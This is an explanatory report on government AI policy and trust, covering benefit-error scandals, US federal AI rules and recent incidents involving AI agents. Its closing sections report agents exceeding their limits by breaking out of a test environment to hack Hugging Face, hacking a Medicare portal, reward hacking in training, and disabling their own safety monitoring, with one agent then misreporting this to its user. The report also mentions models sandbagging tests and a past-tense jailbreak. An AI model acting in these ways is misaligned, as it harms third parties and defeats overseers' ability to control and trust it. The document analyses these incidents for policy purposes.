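# Political leaders' concern about AI trustworthiness and its effect on government AI policy

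## What it means to trust an AI system with a public function

Governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort replies to public consultations and transcribe meetings, and some are preparing to give it work that directly affects people's lives. Political leaders have become concerned about whether such systems are trustworthy, especially in critical public functions. These are state tasks, such as paying benefits, running hospitals or commanding armed forces, whose failure harms many people or endangers security. Leaders who say they do not trust AI can mean different things, and a remedy for one concern may not address the others.

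Suppose a minister has to decide whether an AI agent may handle claims for disability benefits. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools with little supervision. This one would read the application, ask a hospital for missing records, compare the evidence with the rules, and approve or refuse the claim. In the United States, the Social Security Administration (SSA) runs the federal disability programmes. The Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026) cites SSA figures showing that the agency processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025 and still had 830,000 outstanding in March 2026. Eligibility is strict, and the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) explains that every claim goes through a complex, multi-step process before the agency can pay. Claimants go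 without the money while they wait, so a minister who rejects the agent also accepts some harm to them.

The example is close to real. The SSA intends to improve the software behind its disability decisions, including a tool that analyses medical language, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. In June 2026 the agency's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, went further, saying that agents were ready for the agency's main work, provided agencies paired them with rigorous governance and continuous testing, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. By October, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) was describing agents taking on permits and benefits claims across government.

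### Four questions in one decision

The minister's decision depends on whether the system works, whether it does what it is told, whose wishes it serves, and whether anyone can cut off access to it.

Reliability is how consistently a system does its task correctly in the conditions where people use it. An agent might misread a specialist's letter, or cite a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the file. An agent that decided 98 claims in 100 correctly would, at the SSA's volume, get about 46,000 a year wrong. Those 46,000 people would probably not be a random sample. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that performance tends to fall in languages that are rare in the training data. An agent could therefore make more mistakes on a claim with medical records in one of those languages.

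An agent can also be very good at its task and still not do what the department asked. For example, officials might tell it to reduce the backlog but never to close a claim while records are missing. If the agent closes claims early because this improves its figures, it is pursuing the wrong goal, even though it has made no mistake about medicine or law. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. In the extreme case of misalignment, called loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop the system.

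The phrase "the people responsible for it" covers more than one party. The department gives the agent its instructions, but a company made the underlying model, decided what it would refuse to do, and may replace it next year with a version that treats doubtful cases differently. Supplier influence is the company's power to shape, restrict or withdraw a model after a government has come to depend on it. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of its model is about this power.

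Access depends partly on how the department obtained the model. Many companies keep a model on their own computers and let customers send requests to it over the internet. The company can end this service by choice or because its own government orders it to. Other developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so a department that runs one on its own machines is much safer from a cut-off, but it has to maintain and secure the model itself. For most countries, an order to end a service would come from a foreign government. Of the AI models that the research organisation Epoch counted as notable in 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, in figures that Bengio and colleagues reproduce.

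The minister can infer little about the other questions from a good answer to one of them. An old model on a government server may be immune to foreign orders but get one claim in ten wrong. The most accurate agent on the market may belong to a company that can change its terms at short notice.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the act or attitude of relying on something, while trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify relying on it. Philosophers distinguish them because one often occurs without the other. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each case in *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Experienced professionals entrusted billions of dollars to the financier Bernard Madoff, who was running a fraud. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the diseases.

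Both errors could occur in a benefits office. A caseworker who has checked two hundred of the agent's decisions and found them sound may not read the next two hundred, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The caseworker trusts the agent more, although it is no more reliable than before. Or claimants may remember a scandal involving a different computer system and reject the agent, even if it is more accurate than the staff it assists.

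A survey of public trust therefore cannot settle the minister's decision. O'Neill mocks the advertiser's argument that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong, because they can be. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls for "trustworthiness before trust". A government reverses this order if it campaigns to raise confidence in its AI systems before finding out whether they merit it.

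The political theorist Russell Hardin described trust as a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts this formula. On this view, the question "can we trust AI?" is incomplete because it omits the task. The minister might sensibly trust the agent to check that a form is complete but not to refuse a claim.

Hardin's account of why people are trustworthy is more contentious. He held that trustworthy people take on the other party's interests because it is in their own interest to keep the relationship going. This describes a software supplier fairly well, since a company that hopes to renew its contract has good reason to serve the department. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the objection that an employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near him to fantasise about. He meets Hardin's definition,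 since he looks after most of their interests in order to keep them, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. A supplier's commercial interest has the same weakness, because it protects the department where the department can see what is going on, but perhaps not elsewhere.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust a machine. On one influential view, trust exists only where betrayal is possible, and an alarm clock that fails disappoints its owner but does not betray them. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds it unclear what "trusting" an AI system means beyond relying on it. A minister deciding whether to use an AI system does not need to settle this debate, because the decision is about reliance. But the debate does draw attention to the people behind the system, who can betray trust: the developers, the contractor, and the officials who promised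 a human check and then dropped it. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, traces a shift in the same direction, from treating trustworthiness as a property of a single system to treating it as something that also depends on the institutions around it.

In daily life, O'Neill says, people judge trustworthiness by looking for evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. That is hard to do with strangers, opaque institutions and specialist knowledge, so societies build indirect methods such as audits, inspections and professional codes. These can give people a reason to behave well and give outsiders usable evidence, but they can also fail at both. O'Neill describes hospital staff who watch the boxes on a form instead of the patient, and she points out that public trust generally fell over the same decades in which accountability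 systems multiplied. An "AI assurance" certificate would also fail to provide usable evidence if no minister or claimant could interpret it.

### Why testing cannot guarantee behaviour

In one of her Reith Lectures, O'Neill says that people need trust "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete". Guarantees about AI are unusually incomplete because of how developers build these systems.

In older benefits software, a programmer writes the rules. If the law bars payment above a certain income, a line of code contains that limit, and an auditor can find and correct it. Nobody writes such lines for a modern AI model. Its developers build a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. They show the network examples, and when it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of development.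 In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't, often based on human judgements. They then add other software around the model, such as filters that block harmful content. Measures built into or around a model to stop harmful use or behaviour are called safeguards, and they include both these filters and the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

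A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason most governments buy access to models built by others. To turn a model into an agent, developers connect it to tools, perhaps a web browser or a department's case files, and let it work in a loop, in which it plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans the next. Errors can do more harm in this loop because the agent acts on them. If a chatbot misreads a medical letter, a caseworker may catch the mistake in the paragraph it produces, whereas an agent may already have stopped a payment.

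The department therefore cannot look up what its agent will do with an unusual claim. Researchers' techniques for examining a model's inner workings are still unreliable, and often nobody can trace how an input led to an output. The department can only test the agent, and Bengio and colleagues list several reasons why tests can mislead.

Any test covers only a sample of what people will type. Researchers have bypassed a model's safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Test scores can also miss serious faults. In one study, language models tuned to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as the more reliable versions. A benefits department might well ask its supplier for a model that sounds warm. Models have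 also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and some have performed below their ability in experimental tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it may seem.

Developers train AI systems on goals they can measure, such as predicting the next word or pleasing a human rater, and these capture only part of what they want. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet offer a comparable figure for how reliably an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models and advises ministers on their risks, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according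 to The Straits Times's *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Tests are still worth running, because a department that gives the agent ten thousand old claims with known outcomes will learn a good deal about its error rate. Supporters of the technology can fairly add that governments have no guarantee about their human caseworkers either, who get tired and disagree with one another. But caseworkers mostly make their mistakes separately, while a single model used in every office repeats the same fault in all of them, and the department may depend on the supplier to explain it. Developers know which problems arose in training and how the model did in internal tests, and they keep much of this private, partly for legitimate security and intellectual property reasons.

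### Who decides, and with what instruments

The leaders whose trust matters are heads of government, ministers, legislators and senior officials, and their powers differ. A head of government sets priorities and can create new government bodies. In November 2026, for example, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that humans must keep control of AI, announced a cabinet committee on the subject and ordered a review of every department's cyber defences (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A minister decides whether a department uses a system, for which decisions, and with what human checks.

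Legislators pass laws, approve spending and question ministers, but this doesn't always achieve much. In July 2026 the Conservative MP Helen Whately asked how many staff in Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were in teams considering the impact of AI on the welfare system. The answer seven weeks later, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that teams across the department were considering the matter, with no number given. Senior officials have less public authority but often more practical influence, because they draft the contracts, run the trials and are the first to notice when something goes wrong.

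These leaders have six main instruments:

- Purchasing rules set the conditions that a supplier must meet before a public body may buy or use its system.
- Testing, including pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it, gives officials evidence of their own.
- Emergency orders let a government act quickly under powers it already holds, for example to suspend a system or bar a supplier.
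- Voluntary agreements record what a company is willing to do without a legal duty to do it.
- Statutes impose duties that courts and regulators can enforce, but usually take years to write and bring into effect.
- International agreements commit several states to common conduct, which matters because companies sell models far beyond the country where they build them.

Privacy International reports in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) that British officials have described their partnerships with AI companies as "collaborations" and not as "procurement". A department that thinks of its supplier as a collaborator may be slower to put in writing what happens if the relationship breaks down. Testing and contracts also address different worries. Testing can help the minister judge whether the disability agent works and follows instructions, while a contract can require the supplier to give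 notice before it changes the model. Neither is much help if the supplier's own government forbids it to provide the service.

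## Whether the system works: errors in benefits, health and official advice

A supplier usually gives the minister one number, the share of test cases its agent got right. That share is part of reliability, but two agents with the same share can do very different amounts of harm.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow some finer measures from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failure can kill people. One is consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successes, p, and score the task as (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

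One agent might wrongly decide the same 2% of claims every time it sees them, while another has a 2% chance of error on any claim. Both are 98% accurate, but the first is perfectly consistent and the second scores about 0.92 for consistency. An auditor has a fair chance of finding the pattern in the first agent's mistakes, but a claimant it wrongly refused will be refused again on reapplying. The second agent can reach different decisions for two people with identical evidence, though running a claim again will usually expose the mistake.

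*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. A benefits agent might delay one person's payment by a day and stop another's income for a year. In a hospital, a false alarm on a scan leads to a second appointment, whereas a missed tumour may be fatal. Rabanser and colleagues calculate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does terrible damage in the remaining 1%.

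### What 98% accuracy can hide

If the minister's agent decides one million claims in a year and gets 98% of them right, it makes 20,000 errors. Suppose 50,000 of the claimants have medical records in a language the model handles poorly. If the errors fall at random, about 1,000 of these people get a wrong decision, the same 2% as everyone else. If half of the errors fall on them, the agent is still 98% accurate overall, but 10,000 of them, or one in five, get a wrong decision, while the error rate for the other 950,000 claimants drops to about 1%.

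Appeals can correct some of these errors. If all 20,000 are wrongful refusals, and 30% of those claimants appeal and win, 14,000 people still go without money the state owes them, and the other 6,000 get it late. People who struggle with the language of the form will probably struggle with the appeal too, so errors concentrated among them may be the hardest to correct. Few people appeal when the agent pays them too much.

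### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Politicians began to worry about automated errors because of systems much simpler than today's AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, aimed to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The New Daily (2023) explains that the scheme compared people's reported income with tax office data using a process called income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but averaging spread earnings from a longer period evenly across its fortnights.

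A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stop work and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Averaging that income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, including the thirteen fortnights in which the student earned nothing. The system would therefore find A$6,500 of undeclared income that never existed. An expert witness wrote in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method was likely to go wrong for anyone without steady full-time hours, especially students.

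The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. An appeal system can correct individual cases for years without correcting the formula that produces them. Some of these people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, but the department kept using it.

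In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawful the same month. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The commission also criticised Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as a minister and later became prime minister, for failing to make an obvious inquiry about its legality. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission's recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations for the people affected and a clear way to seek a review.

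From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and staff examined those with high scores. The model took into account whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship, which the country's Data Protection Authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. A parent who came under suspicion and could not document even a small part of the childcare costs might have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

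The Dutch government first estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents, and has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but his party won the election two months later and he stayed on as prime minister. The highest administrative court had already abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in 2019, and parliament then changed the law to allow more leniency in cases of hardship. The government later opened a public register of the algorithms it uses and gave the Data Protection Authority the job of coordinating their supervision.

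Robodebt consistently applied arithmetic that people had chosen, and the Dutch model was a conventional risk-scoring system whose output went to human staff. Neither used a modern language model. Better AI would not have fixed either scheme, because the worst faults were in the rules and in officials' reluctance to listen. The scandals are good evidence of how a government behaves once it depends on an automated process, but politicians overreach when they cite them as evidence about today's models.

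### False sources and current reliability figures

A language model can also invent sources, which neither of the older systems could do. In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department about the software behind its penalties for jobseekers. Paoli (2025) wrote in Fortune that the report cited academic papers that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment, and that Deloitte agreed to refund part of the US$290,000 cost.

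The department had assessed the risks of one AI tool, for analysing computer code, and consented to its use, but the errors came from simpler tasks. In a September letter to the finance department, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had also used AI to complete footnotes in the right style and to shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's case, in which the Federal Court had ruled against Robodebt. The letter described a review that caught some errors but not all. Six weeks later Deloitte (2025) apologised to the employment department and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". A newspaper's questions about four of the citations had prompted the firm to investigate.

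False official advice can reach the public directly too. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

Deloitte's in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are old by late-2026 standards, so its footnotes are weak evidence about what a department could buy now. Recent tests are more useful. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From the results, the researchers calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, or sixteen out of sixteen.

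The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures what a model does when it does not know a fact, which is closer to the Deloitte problem. Its "hallucination rate" counts the questions a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share on which the model guessed instead of admitting it did not know. The firm published the rates below in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

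| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1% | 76.6% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 50% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the most consistent model on easy questions, but it also guesses most often when it lacks an answer. A department might reasonably choose it as an agent for reading forms but not for citing case law. The hallucination rate, however, covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model that answers more questions correctly can have a higher rate and still give fewer false answers in total.

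*Humanity's First Exam* probably overstates how often models fail at everyday work, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. A fall from the second column to the third is also partly arithmetic, because a model has more chances to fail over sixteen tries. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, so repeating the question would not reveal the error. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73% of wrong answers. Reading text in images was among the models' weaker skills, which is a concern for offices that handle many scanned forms and handwritten notes.

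The models also tended to fail on the same questions. In one group of four question variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one, while few failed the other three. A department that uses a second model to check the first may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

### The American rules for "high-impact" uses

The main American rules on AI for civilian agencies are in the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It urges agencies to adopt AI faster but sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as rights, health, safety or access to government services. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including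 patient diagnosis, decisions on benefit claims and the detection of benefit fraud. An agency can rebut the presumption for a particular use, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

Before an agency uses a high-impact system, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk. After that, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who operate it, keep suitable human oversight, offer timely human review and appeals where appropriate, and let users and the public give feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these steps or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

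The chief AI officer can also waive requirements for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver, as far as the law allows.

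The rules have large gaps. They do not cover national security systems. They also create no rights for the public, so a claimant could not sue an agency for skipping the tests. The memorandum's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

Compliance has been patchy. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 of these as high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Those entries predate the April deadline, so they show how much agencies still had to do but not whether they later complied.

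When the deadline passed, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 operating high-impact systems, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed no completed independent review. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its high-impact systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had published no update. Waivers were rare, perhaps because reclassifying a system is easier than defending a waiver.

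In a later example, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Internal Revenue Service's list of AI uses was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the tax service short of people with the skills to support new tools. In September 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the service was using AI in hundreds of ways and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The United States is still ahead of the European Union in one respect, because the EU has postponed comparable duties under its AI Act until at least December 2027.

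A dispute over the words "principal basis" may matter more than missed deadlines. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasons that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. The guidance leaves M-25-21 in force, and high-impact uses still need the safeguards or a waiver. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that an AI system can heavily influence who gets the job, by summarising and recommending candidates, without any of the minimum safeguards.

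OPM has a point that agencies were treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact, including trivial ones. But its argument depends on officials really reviewing independently, which automation bias makes less likely. Deloitte also had a human review policy. If agencies applied the same reasoning to benefits, the minister's agent could fall outside the rules if a caseworker merely had to click "approve".

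### Comparing the system with human officials

Supporters of wider use object that nobody holds human officials to such standards. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argues that failing to adopt AI may itself be harming the efficiency and quality of federal hiring. *Humanity's First Exam* provides evidence for this side. People working alone with pen and paper correctly answered 91% of a sample of its final questions, several points below the best models' single-try scores on the full set. And Robodebt was largely a human failure, since officials ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful.

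An AI system's error rate does mean little without a human error rate for comparison. But a lower rate may not show that the system is better, because people and models make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that the categories that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models, and vice versa. Replacing caseworkers with an AI agent could therefore reduce the total number of errors but produce wrong decisions for claimants who used to get correct ones.

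M-25-21 already requires an impact assessment to compare a system's expected benefit with the agency's existing process. For disability claims, the minister could take a random sample of recent cases, with extra cases from small groups, and ask experienced adjudicators to decide the correct outcome of each without knowing who or what had decided it before. The department would then compare the results of caseworkers alone, the agent alone over several runs, and caseworkers using the agent. Testing caseworkers with the agent is essential if people are supposed to check its work.

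The department should count wrongful refusals and wrongful awards separately for each group of claimants, and record how serious the errors are and how many remain uncorrected after an appeal. It should also record how many weeks people wait for a decision. If caseworkers using the agent make fewer serious errors in every group than those working without it, and decide claims sooner, the case for using it is strong. If they do better overall but wrongly refuse more people whose records are handwritten, the department could use the agent only for claims without handwritten records.

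## Whether the system does what it is told: misbehaving agents and loss of control

A blind comparison with experienced adjudicators would show the minister how often the disability agent reaches the right decision, but not what it does to reach it. Suppose a hospital's computer refuses the agent's request for a scan. The agent finds a nurse's password in an old email, logs in as the nurse and takes the file. If it then decides the claim correctly, the comparison counts the case as a success.

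### Mistakes, misalignment and misuse

An agent makes a mistake when it fails at what it is trying to do, for example by reading a date of injury as a date of birth. A misaligned agent may make no mistakes but still, for example, close claims early to improve its figures. Misuse starts with a person, such as a fraudster who hides an instruction in a medical letter to make the agent approve the claim. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but it might also be better at finding passwords. Defences against fraudsters do not stop an agent from misbehaving on its own.

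The stolen password is not misuse, because no outsider was involved. Whether it is a mistake depends on what the agent had reason to know. If it thought the hospital had supplied the password for such requests, it misread the situation, and clearer instructions might fix that. If it recognised that the login belonged to a nurse and used it anyway, it broke a rule to finish the job, which is misalignment even though the goal was the department's own. Investigators can sometimes tell which happened, because many models write out their reasoning before they act. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a running catalogue of such cases, uses a similar test. It scores each incident for how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope, and separately for what it did to avoid detection.

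In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rejected the argument that the agent behind the breach of the company Hugging Face only did what it was told. He was willing to call its behaviour "rogue" because it went far beyond what the developer intended, without implying that the model had malicious goals of its own. Hacking another company, he said, was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to complete the task. Ordinary instructions carry unstated limits, such as not breaking the law to carry them out.

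### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, in a campaign of about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI (2026) said that it had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and that the test environment had no direct access to the internet. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, broke in and took what they could use to cheat. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was already selling, and an unreleased research model that did most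 of the damage.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), which cites the company's technical report. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, according to the email company Paubox.

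Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its network. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on July 21. OpenAI could have known much earlier. Sabin reports that one of its teams had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about two months before, and that a security alert on June 27 led on-call staff to the agents' improvised message board, but they decided that the test did not need to stop.

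OpenAI first said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Its August technical report gives more detail. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules.

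OpenAI also found that it had partly trained the models to do this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained and copied the original, and was rewarded. This is called reward hacking, when a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend. Because training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, the agent became more likely to cheat again. Over one training run, the models increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment.

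### The Medicare portal

The breach in Australia happened about three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

In the early hours of June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Its task had nothing to do with hacking, so this case is harder to attribute to an unusual test than the Hugging Face breach.

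The direct harm was slight. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had accessed anyone's personal details. The agent also read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of "billions" of past runs. At 2.42am Australian time on September 10, the company emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare. Its staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

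About 92 days therefore passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded the breach. For the next 29, it knew but did not tell Australia. The Australian government then took nine days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. A legal duty to report quickly could have removed most of the 29-day delay. Shortening the first period would take a duty to monitor agents while they work, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

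The passages of the email that Information Age quotes describe what the agent reached, but not why it acted as it did. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies have largely blamed comparable incidents on minor operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and on tasks so hard that the agents resorted to cheating.

### Australia's response

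Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the same. He conceded that its direct implications were "minor" but argued that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported in September that laws due to start in 2027 might require companies to report such breaches. The government had begun to take a tougher line before it learned of the breach, which probably strengthened a policy already under way.

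On November 10 Australian ministers announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break mandatory safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government quickly of cyber incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Parliament has yet to pass the legislation.

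The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. One was to consider a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply if a company's model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The offence would fill a gap, because criminal law usually requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to hack Medicare. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

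The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". But it recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, and accepting that recommendation commits the government to very little. The ministers went further than the review in their announcement, promising binding rules with penalties.

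The review also proposes closer ties between the government and the companies. It suggests exchanging staff with them and encouraging them to set up research and safety work in Australia, to give the government more leverage. That might work, since the developers know most about their models, but a government seeking a company's investment may hesitate to fine it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who can test models and investigate incidents. Staff exchanges could be part of the answer, but they would make the regulator somewhat less independent.

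The review also criticised the government. The government's procedures for cyber incidents worked well for malicious activity, but their designers had not planned for an incident involving an agent with no attacker behind it. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

The United States, where OpenAI is based, has been more lenient. President Donald Trump said in July that his administration was considering AI controls but had to stay ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). He has since urged the industry to regulate itself.

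### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, OpenAI published two cases involving its internal safety monitoring. The harm was even smaller, but the cases bear more directly on whether people can keep control of AI systems.

On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol disabled the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. Earlier, while searching the company's chat history, it had received an instruction not to send messages, and it took this as a reason to disable the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a program's monitor while moving the program, to match a version it was copying. The agent then told its user that it had not removed the monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards,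 then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

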